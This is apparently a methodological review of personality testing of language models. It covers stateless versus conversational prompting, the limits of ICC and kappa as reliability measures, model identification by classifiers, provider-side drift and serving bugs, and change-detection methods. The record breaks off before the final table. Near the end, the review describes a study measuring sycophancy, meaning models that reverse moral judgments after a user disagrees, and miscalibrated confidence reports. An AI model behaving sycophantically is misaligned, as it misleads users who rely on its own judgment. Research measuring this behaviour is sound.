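Asking each item in a separate, stateless query gives researchers more control. Every model gets the same text, the order of the items can't matter, and a chance answer affects only one item. The model also has less evidence that it is taking a personality test. This is clearly the right method for measuring how a model answers before a conversation has influenced it.

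Sandhan and colleagues call a test that leaves out conversation a "Disney World" test, because people use these models in conversations. Kovač and colleagues argue that results from minimal contexts may be a poor guide to a model in use. *Don't Ask* (2026) gives this objection some support. The study tracked eight models over ten turns with probes, which estimate states such as wellbeing from a model's internal activity. The wellbeing estimate fell by 0.63 standard deviations from turn 1 to turn 10, but by 0.17 from turn 2 to turn 10. A profile built from single items uses only first turns, which were the least typical in this study.

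Repeated fresh runs can also miss changes within a conversation. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), the personas' questionnaire scores varied little between conversations but rose during a conversation in four of five models, so fresh runs alone would have made these personas look stable. Such drift is not universal. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) detected no drift in self-reported ADHD scores across turns 3, 6 and 9 of unscripted conversations, although observers' ratings of the personas fell. In the default condition of *Stable Personas* (2026), Gemini's mean self-report score rose from 12.4 at turn 6 to 15.6 at turn 18, while GPT 5.1's went from 16.0 to 16.2.

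CAPE's alternative to single items isn't realistic. By the end of its questionnaire, the model has a history of 119 answered personality items, which few users would create. Sandhan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested open-ended conversations. They argue that history makes scores more representative, on the grounds that it brought the scores of role-played characters closer to human ratings of those characters. The improvement was small. The mean error fell from 6.94 to 6.45 with GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 with GPT-4-Turbo, while random answers had an error of 8.21.

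The argument for shared context is stronger when the aim is to simulate survey respondents. A real person's answers are correlated, and *SCBO* (2026) notes that separate prompts predict each answer independently, while answers in a batch can build on earlier ones. If a model's predictions leave open whether a respondent is outgoing, separate requests may produce someone who loves parties in one answer and avoids them in the next. Shared context could make the simulated person more coherent, even though the dependence it creates between answers spoils independent measurements of the model.

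Kreutner and colleagues simulated 7,530 respondents to an American election survey, who had rated their feelings toward social groups from 0 to 100. With Llama-3.3-70B, the average distance between the simulated and real distributions was 14.73 when each question had a fresh context (single-item mode), 14.18 when the questions were asked in one conversation (sequential mode) and 13.56 when they were asked all at once (battery mode). The error for individual respondents hardly changed between modes, and one small model, Gemma-3-4B, matched the real distribution best in single-item mode.

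Battery mode also needed 723 input tokens per respondent, compared with 4,288 for single items and 8,216 for sequential questions. Kreutner and colleagues recommend it as the default for questionnaires with long persona descriptions, provided researchers first check it on the model they are using. They tested how closely models' answers resemble people's, so their results don't show which mode best measures a model's own tendencies.

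For that purpose, the procedure of Kovač and colleagues offers most of what both sides want. A researcher can store several realistic conversations and send each item in a separate request after each of them, and also with an empty history. The empty history gives the model's default tendency, and the stored conversations show how far ordinary use moves it. With a 44-item questionnaire, five conversations and the empty history, one run takes 264 requests. Repeating the requests with the same conversations separates variation between histories from variation between repeats.

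## Nine models tested five times each, and fifty models asked the same item twice

When each item is sent in its own request, most of the variation between runs comes from sampling and server arithmetic. Sha, Tao and colleagues tested nine models this way in April 2026. The nine were two models each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, plus DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Kimi-K2. Each model answered seven questionnaires five times in English and five times in Chinese. The questionnaires covered the Big Five, moral foundations, Jungian personality types, utilitarian judgment, moral disengagement, social dominance and sadistic impulses. With 157 items per run, the design required 14,130 requests before any retries. The team left the temperature, top-p and seed at each provider's defaults, which may differ between providers.

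The models generally scored high on traits related to self-control and helping others, and low on dominance and harmful intent. Sha and colleagues also report that repeated runs were highly reproducible. Reliability was generally high for single items, although it varied with the trait and the language. Two runs of the same model also gave more similar profiles than runs of different models did, based on 20 trait scores, each rescaled to a range of 0 to 1.

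The comparison of distances is a weak test on its own. If every model's score on a trait has a run-to-run variance of σ², the expected squared distance between two runs is:

same model: 2σ²

different models: 2σ² + (difference between the models' long-run means)²

The expected squared distance between two runs is larger for different models than for the same model whenever the models differ at all, so how much larger it is matters much more than the fact that it is larger. Suppose that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 and that two models' means are 0.1 apart. The expected squared distance is then 0.08 within a model and 0.09 between the models, so the runs would be almost useless for telling the models apart.

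### What the ICC measures

Sha and colleagues measured reliability with a form of the intraclass correlation called ICC(3,1):

ICC(3,1) = (MS_R − MS_E) / (MS_R + (k − 1) × MS_E)

Here k is the number of runs, which is five. When the ICC compares items, MS_R is k times the variance of the items' average answers. MS_E is the variance that remains after subtracting each item's average and each run's average. With many items, the formula comes to roughly:

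ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between runs)

For example, if the variance is 1.2 between items and 0.2 between runs, MS_E is 0.2 and MS_R is 0.2 + 5 × 1.2 = 6.2. The ICC is then (6.2 − 0.2)/(6.2 + 0.8), or 0.86. The table compares this case with three others.

| Pattern of answers | Variance between items | Variance between runs | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over the scale, with some variation between runs | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.86 |
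| Close to one value for every item, with little variation between runs | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Spread over the scale and identical in every run | 1.2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The same number for every item in every run | 0 | 0 | Undefined (0/0) |

A model with an ICC of 0.50 can therefore be steadier than one with an ICC of 0.86. Its answers have a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.22, about half the other model's 0.45, but its ICC is lower because its answers also differ little from item to item. *Elder-Sim* (2026), a study of simulated elderly people, gives the usual labels for ICC values: poor below 0.50, moderate up to 0.74, good up to 0.89 and excellent from 0.90. By these labels the steadier model is only just "moderate" and the other is "good". A model that gives the same number for every item in every run is perfectly consistent, but its ICC is undefined, so an analysis that skips undefined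 values would leave it out.

Reporting the run-to-run standard deviation next to the ICC solves this problem. AI Psychometrics Lab's *Synthetic Personality Signatures of Large Language Models Under Stateless Repeated Administration* (2026), an unsigned web report, gives standard deviations from 0.57 points for GPT-5.2 to 4.27 for Gemini 3 Flash, on trait scores that range from 24 to 120. These figures are based on very few runs.

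ICC(3,1) is also unaffected by a shift that applies equally to every item in a run. If a model answered every item one point higher in its second run, the ICC would still be 1. *Elder-Sim* uses a version for absolute agreement, which would count the shift as a difference. The choice of version probably matters little for stateless calls made within a few days, because the model answers each item without seeing the others. It would matter much more if each run were a single conversation.

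A related coefficient, ICC(3,k), gives the reliability of an average over k runs and is higher than ICC(3,1) whenever ICC(3,1) is between 0 and 1. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) reports single-run values of 0.93 to 0.99 for several measures and values above 0.999 for averages of four runs. Under the formulas, averaging four runs raises a single-run value of 0.93 to 0.98 and one of 0.99 to 0.997. Either the values above 0.999 belong to measures with single-run reliability above 0.99, or some of the figures are wrong.

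### Comparing items and comparing models

An ICC also depends on what it compares. Sha and colleagues' item-level ICC compares one model's answers to different items in one language. A high value means that the model consistently rates some statements higher than others. Any model with the shared pattern would do this, so a high value doesn't show that the model has a profile of its own.

Suppose 1.0 of the example's variance of 1.2 between items comes from a pattern that all the models share, and 0.2 from the model's own preferences. Two runs of this model then correlate at 1.2/1.4, or 0.86, but one run of this model and one run of a different model still correlate at 1.0/1.4, or 0.71. Most of the apparent reliability would come from statements that the models all rate high or all rate low. Calculating this correlation between runs of different models would show how much of the reliability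 is specific to each model.

Questionnaires with different answer scales can also raise an ICC. The seven questionnaires use scales of 1 to 5, 0 to 5, 1 to 7 and 0 to 10. Sha and colleagues rescale the answers to calculate distances and identify models, but their description of the ICC doesn't mention rescaling. A model that always answered near the middle of the scale would give 3 on the two shorter scales, 4 on the seven-point scale and 5 on the longest. Its raw answers would have a variance of about 0.35 between items just because the scales differ. With a run-to-run variance of 0.2, its ICC would be 0.64, although it expressed no preference between any two statements.

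A claim about differences between models needs a coefficient that compares models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) provides this with a questionnaire written for language models. Its scales include deference and boldness, and their model-level correlations across runs were all at least 0.965. The paper describes this as stability across repeated samples from the same 25 models, without assuming that the scales would work equally well for other models.

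A correlation across items is more informative when two conditions use the same items. In *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), GPT-4o mini rated how easily English metaphors evoke a mental image. Ratings from two sessions correlated at 0.98 through the API but at 0.66 through the ChatGPT interface. The metaphors were the same, so the choice of items can't explain the gap. The result doesn't identify the cause, but it is good evidence that a reliability coefficient describes both a model and the way researchers access it.

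### Identifying a model from a held-out run

The best evidence for distinct profiles in Sha and colleagues' study is that standard classifiers could often identify which model had produced a run. The researchers trained the classifiers on four of the five runs and tested them on the remaining one. Each test included 18 profiles, one for each of the nine models in each of two languages. Holding out each run in turn gave 90 attempted identifications.

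| Information given to the classifier | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scored answers | Held-out run | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| Only which answers were missing | Held-out run | 0.67 to 0.78 |
| Scored and missing answers | Held-out run | about 0.84 |
| Trained on English runs | Chinese runs | up to 0.78 |
| Trained on Chinese runs | English runs | up to 0.73 |

Guessing would be right 11% of the time, so the runs clearly contain information about which model produced them. The differences between 0.81 and 0.84 are too small to interpret, since they amount to two or three profiles out of 90.

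The classifier could make errors by confusing closely related models, even if each model were quite consistent. If two of the nine always gave the same answers as each other, a classifier would get about half of their 20 profiles wrong, and overall accuracy could not exceed about 0.89. The two Claude models had the most similar profiles of the nine, and the profiles of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were also close to theirs.

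A classifier can identify models accurately even when their answers vary between runs. Suppose two models answer each item independently, and the first chooses 5 with a probability of 60% and the second with a probability of 40%. Both otherwise choose 4. Each model would give the same answer to an item in two runs only 52% of the time. But over 157 items, the first would give about 94 fives and the second about 63, with a standard deviation of roughly 6 for each. A classifier that counts fives would correctly identify which model produced a run more than 99% of the time.

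The classifiers can also use any quirk that repeats. A model might stand out because it gives an unusual answer to one item about sadism or declines to answer certain questions. The table shows that the classifiers can identify models quite well from missing answers alone. Successful identification is therefore evidence of a repeatable response pattern, but the pattern doesn't have to correspond to extraversion or any other trait.

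The tests across languages are more demanding because the classifier has to recognize a model from questions with entirely different wording. An accuracy of 0.78 means the classifier identified 35 of 45 profiles correctly. Each model supplied five profiles, and if those five are nearly alike, the classifier will tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong. The result is then closer to recognizing seven models out of nine than to 35 separate successes. The result still supports the claim that part of a model's pattern survives translation, which repeating one prompt could not show.

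### Retries and missing answers

Sha and colleagues' program tried an item up to five times and kept the first valid answer. It retried items answered "N/A", even though the prompt instructed the models to give that reply if a statement had no stable equivalent for an AI.

If a model declines an item with probability q on each of five independent attempts in a run, the answer is missing from that run with probability q⁵. The ICC calculation included only items with valid answers in all five runs, so it included a given item with probability (1 − q⁵)⁵.

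| Chance of declining one attempt | Missing after five attempts | Item stays in the ICC |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 85% |
| 80% | 33% | 14% |
| 95% | 77% | 0.06% |

If a model declines an item half the time, its responses to that item are about as inconsistent as they can be, yet the item would usually look fully answered. Items that models decline more often tend to drop out of the ICC. The reliability figures therefore describe the items that models rated and don't capture changes between answering and declining.

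After all the attempts, 13.32% of answers were still missing, so the models could have declined anywhere from 13.32% to about 67% of the time on the first attempt. The rate was 13.32% if some items always failed and the rest never did. It was 0.1332^(1/5), or about 67%, if every item had the same chance of failing on each attempt. Sha and colleagues kept the raw output of every attempt, so they could calculate the exact rate and report how often a model switched between declining and answering.

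Leaving these gaps out of the trait average can change a score even when the remaining answers stay the same. The four extraversion items in the earlier example had scores of 4, 4, 4 and 3, for an average of 3.75. If the model declines the last item in the next run, the average of the remaining three is 4.00. A single valid answer is also enough to produce a trait score.

The study's separate analysis of missing answers makes up for some of this. Models left out items on feelings, personal history and social life especially often, and the gaps were consistent enough to help identify the models. Dropping these items as ordinary missing data would have discarded a repeatable part of the models' behavior. However, the "missing" category combines statements that an item doesn't apply, refusals, empty replies and text that the program couldn't interpret.

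### Fifty models and repeated items

In a larger study, *The Pinocchio Dimension*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models at a temperature of 1.0, one item at a time. Psychologists often reuse statements, so some wordings appeared twice.

Three items appeared twice in the same questionnaire with identical prompts. Across fifty models, this made 150 pairs of answers, and both answers were valid in 139 of them. The two answers matched in 70.5% of these valid pairs, close to the 73% that the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* reported for people. After Plisiecki and colleagues standardized the answers to each item, the correlation between the first and second answers was 0.550.

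The agreement rate can be high even when the models don't differ from one another. If every model answered 4 with a probability of 0.8 and 5 with a probability of 0.2, a model's two answers would match 68% of the time, but the correlation across models would be zero because only chance would separate their answers. The correlation of 0.550 is therefore better evidence that models differ consistently on these items. It comes from only three items, though, and other items could give very different values.

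Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same answer scale. For each model, Plisiecki and colleagues averaged the standardized answers to these items separately for each questionnaire. The two averages correlated at 0.915 across the 50 models. The prompts were not identical, since each included its own questionnaire's instructions. That makes the high correlation more impressive, but it also means that 0.550 and 0.915 come from different items under slightly different conditions.

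### Why averages are steadier than single answers

A simple model of the answers shows how both figures can be true. Suppose that the variation in standardized answers between models has three independent parts:

- C, a tendency that a model shows on all the items;
- S, a preference of that model that is specific to one item but repeats whenever a researcher asks it;
- E, chance variation between repeats.

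The parts add up to 1. A single answer repeats C and S but not E, so its correlation between presentations is C + S. If that is 0.55, E is 0.45. When a researcher averages m items, C stays the same because it points in the same direction on every item. The other two parts partly cancel out, and each has its variance divided by m:

r(m) = (C + S/m) / (C + S/m + E/m)

With 35 items, a C of about 0.13 gives the observed correlation of 0.915, leaving 0.42 for S. The estimate is rough because it assumes the 35 items were as steady as the other three. But it shows that models need to share only a small part of the variation across items for their averages to become quite reliable.

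The table's second column uses these values. The third leaves out any shared tendency, and the last uses a correlation of 0.2 between a model's errors on different items within a presentation.

| Items averaged | Shared tendency of 0.13, independent errors | No shared tendency, independent errors | Shared tendency of 0.13, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
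| 12 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 35 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Averaging doesn't make models easier to tell apart if the items have nothing in common, because the differences between models shrink at the same rate as the chance variation. An average over statements about punctuality, music and anger would have this problem unless something linked a model's answers to them. The items of a good trait scale should have more in common than those of a mixed set, so their average should become reliable with fewer items.

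This explains how a model's profile can be steady even when its single answers are not. For a trait measured with twelve items, the correlation between runs could be 0.81 even though the correlation for each answer is only 0.55. With a two-item scale, the same model's correlation would be only 0.60, so two studies may find different levels of stability because their questionnaires differ in length.

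### Errors that averaging leaves in place

The errors in the last column don't fully cancel out. By the formula given earlier for correlated answers, they add (E/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] to the variance of the average, where ρ is the correlation between errors. As m grows, this approaches ρE instead of zero. In the example, the correlation between presentations cannot exceed 0.13/(0.13 + 0.2 × 0.45), or about 0.59, however many items the questionnaire contains.

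Stateless calls avoid the correlated errors of a shared conversation, but requests can still share an error if the provider changes something between two presentations. Plisiecki and colleagues reached all 50 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other providers. They acknowledge that OpenRouter may add system prompts or use server settings that researchers can't see. If all the requests in one presentation went through a different setup, the answers to every item could shift together.

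Biases that stay the same in both presentations raise the correlation instead, because the formula includes them in C. A model that tends to choose high numbers will have a high average both times, and Plisiecki and colleagues do not describe reversing any of the 35 items before averaging. Meyer and colleagues found that this tendency accounted for most of the variation between models in their study, so part of the 0.915 may well reflect it.

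Plisiecki and colleagues gave each model one score per questionnaire and looked for the dimension that best separated the models across all 45 questionnaires. This dimension, the study's main result, accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the scores. They interpret it as the degree to which a model presents itself as having inner experiences, such as feelings, mental images and an inner voice.

The researchers' check suggests that this interpretation is incomplete. Three psychology students rated 300 of the items without seeing the models' answers, and the researchers could compare 289 of these with the main dimension. Items more strongly linked to the dimension tended to be more about inner life (correlation 0.225), but agreeing with them also tended to portray a person less favorably (correlation −0.385). Both associations remained when all the ratings were considered together. The dimension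 may therefore combine a willingness to claim experiences with a willingness to accept unflattering statements. Averaging more items of the same kind would give a steadier measure of that mixture without separating its parts.

The published intervals around the 50 models' positions also leave out run-to-run variance. Plisiecki and colleagues calculated them by resampling the 45 questionnaires while keeping each model's recorded answers fixed, so the intervals show how much a position depends on the choice of questionnaires. To find out how much a position would change if the model answered again, the researchers would have to repeat all of the nearly 1,400 items, and they repeated only 35.

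## The same model name tested on two dates

Companies can change a model, or the system that serves it, without changing its name. Repeats collected within a few days are therefore weak evidence that a profile will last.

In an early test across dates, Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024, *Personality testing of Large Language Models*) tested GPT-3 on 9 and 14 December 2022. After a reviewer asked for more models, they tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama 3 and Mixtral on 24 and 29 June 2024. Each model answered 232 items on the Big Five (with the BFI-2), the six-trait HEXACO model, the dark triad, self-consciousness, impression management and political orientation. The researchers ran the GPT models in OpenAI's Playground at its preset settings, Llama 3 and Mixtral on a Perplexity test site, and Gemini in Google's ordinary app. They prompted the models to pretend to be human.

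To compare the two dates, they calculated an ICC and a weighted Cohen's kappa over the items of each scale:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Larger gaps between answers lower the agreement score more. Identical answers score 1, and answers that agree no better than chance score 0. Llama 3 reached at least a fair ICC on 17 of the 21 scales and GPT-4o on 16, compared with 6 for GPT-4 and 5 for Gemini. Bodroža and colleagues conclude that the models have limited temporal stability.

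These coefficients can be misleading for scales with few items or little variation. On the four-item altruism scale, GPT-4o's average over the two dates was 4.88, and the standard deviation implies scores of 4.75 and 5.00. The model must have answered 5 to every item on one date and given a single 4 on the other, yet its kappa was 0.00.

GPT-4's BFI-2 results show that agreement on items and stability of trait scores can also diverge. The last column below is calculated from the standard deviations in the paper.

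| Trait | Weighted kappa | Average score | Change between dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotionality | −0.23 | 2.33 | 0.00 |
| Extraversion | −0.03 | 3.25 | about 0.16 |
| Agreeableness | 0.49 | 3.58 | about 0.50 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.20 | 3.67 | 0.00 |
| Open-mindedness | −0.17 | 3.71 | about 0.08 |

The trait with the best agreement had the largest change in its score. On two others, GPT-4's answers agreed less than chance would predict, but the changes cancelled out and the scores stayed the same. The low kappas are good evidence that GPT-4's individual answers were inconsistent, but they don't show that its profile changed.

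Newer models have superseded all seven. Shao and colleagues later found high agreement between repeated runs of nine newer models, but they collected those runs within eight days. Dong and colleagues describe a two-week test of GPT-3.5-Turbo that spanned two versions and found no significant change in the model's average Big Five scores.

### Why runs from one afternoon cannot detect drift

Bodroža and colleagues say that no model received an update between their two dates. If so, the differences they found came mostly from run-to-run variance, and two runs a minute apart might have differed just as much. With only one run per date, we can't distinguish run-to-run variance from a change in the models.

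The earlier formula for comparing two models also applies to one model on two dates. With a run-to-run variance of σ², a shift of d in the long-run average and n independent runs on each date, the expected squared difference between the two averages is:

2σ²/n + d²

If σ is 0.2 and nothing has changed, two single runs typically differ by about 0.28. With 20 runs on each date, the averages typically differ by about 0.06, so a shift of 0.2 would stand out. A hundred runs in one afternoon give a good estimate of σ but no information about d, because they all come from the same state of the service. Wang and colleagues ran their 100 repeats in the same environment to control prompts and measure randomness, which was reasonable for that purpose but ruled out any test of drift.

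In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score the effects of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days, in fresh chats. When Mistral's service changed halfway through, the average size of its scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50. The average difference per action between its two runs on the same day also fell, from 0.66 points to 0.46. Someone who tested Mistral only on one day after the change would have found it fairly consistent and had no reason to suspect that its judgments had recently become milder.

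### A new model, a new system prompt or a server fault

The most obvious cause of drift is that the provider has started serving a new model under the same name. A provider may offer both a general name, or alias, and a dated version such as gpt-4-0125-preview. Lin warns that an alias is not a stable basis for replication, citing Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's performance changed substantially between its March and June 2023 versions. A dated version is safer, but users have to trust the provider to keep serving the same model under it.

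The model can also stay the same while its instructions change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Testers who write their own system prompt over an API avoid most of this problem, unless an intermediary adds its own instructions. A new safety filter could also change test results by turning answers into refusals.

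Faults in the serving system can change answers even when the model and the instructions stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that affected Claude models in August and September of that year:

- A routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.
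- A misconfiguration on 25 August sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English replies.
- New code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

The compiler bug matters especially for questionnaires, because the most probable token is often the digit that a tester records. Anthropic had already found in December 2024 that its servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. A tester could easily mistake the effect of a dropped token for ordinary rounding noise.

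If the routing error gave each request an independent 0.8% chance of reaching the wrong server, about 30% of runs that sent 44 items separately would contain at least one affected answer. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to reach the same wrong server. If this happened to a tester's requests, a few runs could consist mostly of affected answers while the rest were normal.

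The effect of the bugs also depended on the platform used to reach the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service, and the other two bugs did not affect third-party platforms. One tester could therefore have received answers from a faulty system while another, using the same model on the same day, received answers from a working one. Anthropic says it was slow to diagnose the bugs partly because its evaluations were noisy and because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. Claude has no chance to recover from a mistake when its whole answer is one digit.

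### Thirty days of daily tests

Vasilyev identified three changes in the services he tested. The table compares the affected days with the other days, except for Mistral, where it compares them with the days before the change.

| Service | Affected days in 2026 | Change in the answers | Sign of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18–21 and 23–24 September | Comments 16% longer; average reform score 3.41 instead of 3.67 | The model gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January |
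| Mistral's chatbot | From 27 September | Milder scores; comments on actions about three times as long | A renamed option, and a missing mode the next day |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 15, 16, 18, 19 and 21 September | Zero scores rose from 0.3% to 8.0% | None |

The evidence for the Sonnet change is fairly strong, because Vasilyev defined the affected days by the cutoff the model reported, not by the scores. On 22 September the model gave its usual cutoff again, and its comments and ratings returned to normal for that day. For Opus, he chose the unusual days based on the answers, which makes a difference easy to find. He therefore also compared all the days before 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, with all the later days, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. His tests treat the days as interchangeable, so the p-values are too small if neighboring days tend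 to resemble each other.

Apart from these episodes, drift was slow. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than runs on the same day. Vasilyev attributes this increase mainly to item order, which he changed every day but kept the same for both runs of a day. For every model except Mistral, runs 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than runs one day apart. Item order is unlikely to explain this further increase, since it differed between any two days.

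Vasilyev used consumer chat products, so his results don't show how often dated API versions change. He also cites a study by Cen and colleagues, who queried twelve models almost daily during the 2024 American election season. They found both gradual drift and sudden changes, some of which matched no known update.

### Detecting a changed model from its outputs

Chauvin and colleagues developed a very cheap test for models whose APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities. The tester sends a single letter, "x", requests one token, and records the log probabilities of the leading candidates. Repeating this gives an average for each token at each time, and the test statistic is the average gap between the two sets of averages:

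S = (1/m) Σ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|

Here m is the number of tokens observed. To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, the software repeatedly shuffles the samples between the two times and recalculates S.

The researchers tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. The method ranked an altered model above an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 88% for a multiple-choice algebra test and 67% for a method that compares longer replies. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 and $146 for the alternatives. The main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities, which the method needs.

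They then monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months. At six of the ten providers, they flagged 36 likely changes in about 31 endpoint-years, or a little over one per endpoint per year. The providers have not confirmed these suspected changes, some of which may have had no noticeable effect on replies.

Testers without log probabilities can compare the output text instead. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to features such as word count and the share of long words. The test distinguished between pairs of models, but the work had not yet focused on chat models. Vasilyev's results suggest that this approach could miss some changes. When Sonnet changed, the length of its comments changed too, but the Opus comments stayed the same length while the scores moved toward zero.

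*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats change detection as a trade-off between false alarms, missed changes and cost. An hourly test with a 5% threshold would produce about 36 false alarms a month even if nothing changed, so a tester needs to use a stricter threshold or wait for a difference to persist. A real change in the reply to "x" may also leave questionnaire answers unchanged, so the tester still has to repeat some of the questionnaire items.

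### Separating wording from date

Shao and colleagues ran their main prompt, Prompt A, from 10 to 17 April 2026 and a reworded version, Prompt B, from 25 to 28 June. The English versions differ only in their opening lines. Prompt A begins by stating that the model is "now completing" the questionnaire, while Prompt B asks it to "please complete" it, and the instruction to choose one option also differs slightly. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have changed between the two runs. At the rate Chauvin and colleagues observed, nine endpoints would change about twice in total during the ten weeks between the collections. That rate may not apply to the providers Shao and colleagues used, but the risk of a change is too large to ignore.

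Random variation also inflates the study's measure of prompt sensitivity. For each trait, Shao and colleagues matched a Prompt A run with a Prompt B run and averaged the absolute differences. Even if neither the wording nor the date had any effect, normally distributed scores with a run-to-run standard deviation of σ would differ by about 1.13σ on average. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were among the most repeatable models and also had relatively small differences between prompts, as would be expected from this noise alone. Calculating the same measure between pairs of Prompt A runs would provide the missing baseline.

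To separate wording from date, a researcher has to run both prompts on both dates. Here are some invented average scores:

| | April | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 3.60 | 3.80 |
| Prompt B | 3.65 | 3.85 |

A study with only Prompt A in April and Prompt B in June would find a difference of 0.25 and might attribute it to the wording. With all four averages, the effects are:

wording = [(B_April − A_April) + (B_June − A_June)] / 2 = 0.05

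date = [(A_June − A_April) + (B_June − B_April)] / 2 = 0.20

If the gap between the prompts differed between April and June by more than chance would explain, the change in the model would also have altered its sensitivity to wording. Adding only Prompt A in June would have taken another 14,130 requests, not counting retries, and would have been enough to measure the wording effect on that date and the drift under Prompt A. On each date, the researcher should alternate the two prompts throughout the day so that a short fault affects both about equally.

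A small set of control items, sent every day with identical text and settings, would also show roughly when a change happened. The best controls are items on which the model divides its answers between options. If it gives the same answer 99.9% of the time, a moderate change in the probabilities will rarely be visible.

### What to record

Lin recommends recording the exact model version, the date and time, and all settings, and archiving the full prompts and raw replies. Testers should also record the access route and any system fingerprint, a code for the server configuration that some APIs return. A new fingerprint is a good reason to repeat the control items, but an unchanged one doesn't guarantee the same answers. Asking the model for its knowledge cutoff takes little effort and revealed the Sonnet change, although Opus gave the same cutoff throughout its unusual days.

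Recording the exact time of each run lets testers check old results against faults that become public later. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the September faults, reported on 12 September that the second fault also affected Opus 3. A researcher who had tested that model in late August could then mark the affected runs and repeat them. Once a provider retires a version, people outside the company normally can't repeat the test, and they can check the original scores only against the archived replies.

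## Stable questionnaire answers and what models then do

Even if a profile stays the same across repeated runs, rewording and a change of date, it describes only how a model answers questionnaires. People who use such profiles often want to know how the model will behave, such as how much risk it will take or whether it will give way when a user disagrees. In June 2026, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* tested whether questionnaires can show this by giving 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, both questionnaires and tasks.

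One questionnaire was the 44-item Big Five Inventory. The other followed the *theory of planned behavior*, which holds that people's attitude to an action, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control shape their intention, and that the intention predicts the action. Its 13 items name a task and a strategy. For example, the model rates from 1 to 7 how far it intends to follow a loss-averse strategy in a card game. Each model rated two contrasting strategies for each of four tasks:

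- **Risk-taking:** In each of 20 rounds, the model chose how many cards to turn over, from 0 to 32. More cards could earn more, but a loss card wiped out the round's gains.
- **Sycophancy:** The model judged 52 moral dilemmas, then judged each again after the user suggested the opposite answer. The score is the share of answers it changed.
- **Honesty:** The model answered 30 knowledge questions and gave its confidence in each answer twice.
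- **Implicit bias:** The model sorted words such as "peace" and "violence" between two social groups.

To make each model's answers vary, the researchers combined three temperatures, three seeds and three short system prompts, one of them empty, for 27 conditions. In a second version they kept the temperature at 0.2 and assigned 30 personas, such as a bus driver and a former Olympic discus thrower. They ran both versions with the questionnaire and the task in one conversation, and again with the two in separate API calls.

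### How stable the Big Five scores were

Across the 27 conditions, the standard deviation of a model's score on a Big Five trait averaged 0.13 to 0.21 on the five-point scale. The intraclass correlations (ICCs) for comparing models were 0.83 to 0.96. These are probably for averages over many conditions, because differences between models accounted for only 24% to 52% of the variance in single scores, by a rank-based measure. Averaging 27 runs increases reliability from 0.24 to 0.90, or from 0.52 to 0.97.

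The researchers also checked whether a model that scored slightly above its own average under one combination of settings did so again in a second conversation with the same settings. Departures from the average were barely correlated between the two conversations, at 0.01 for openness, 0.02 for extraversion, 0.03 for conscientiousness, 0.07 for agreeableness and 0.10 for neuroticism. Each model stayed close to its own average, and its small departures were almost entirely noise.

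The low reliabilities matter because the main test of prediction correlated scores with behavior across the conditions within each model. A correlation can't exceed the square root of the scores' reliability, so it could reach at most 0.10 for openness and 0.32 for neuroticism. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the Big Five could hardly have predicted behavior in this test, however well they describe the differences between models.

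The researchers reject measurement noise as an explanation, partly because Cronbach's alpha matched human levels when the models had personas. But the models gave all 44 answers in one reply, which can raise alpha without making the score repeatable. Personas do provide a fairer test for some traits, since they raised the repeatability of openness from 0.01 to 0.61 and of extraversion from 0.02 to 0.33, although that of conscientiousness reached only 0.06.

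### Prediction in shared and separate conversations

The table gives the average correlations between behavior and the best Big Five trait and best planned-behavior scale for each task, across the 27 conditions. Positive values are in the direction the researchers expected, except for intention and implicit bias, where they expected a negative correlation. The last column shows whether a model's behavior under given settings repeated when the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation.

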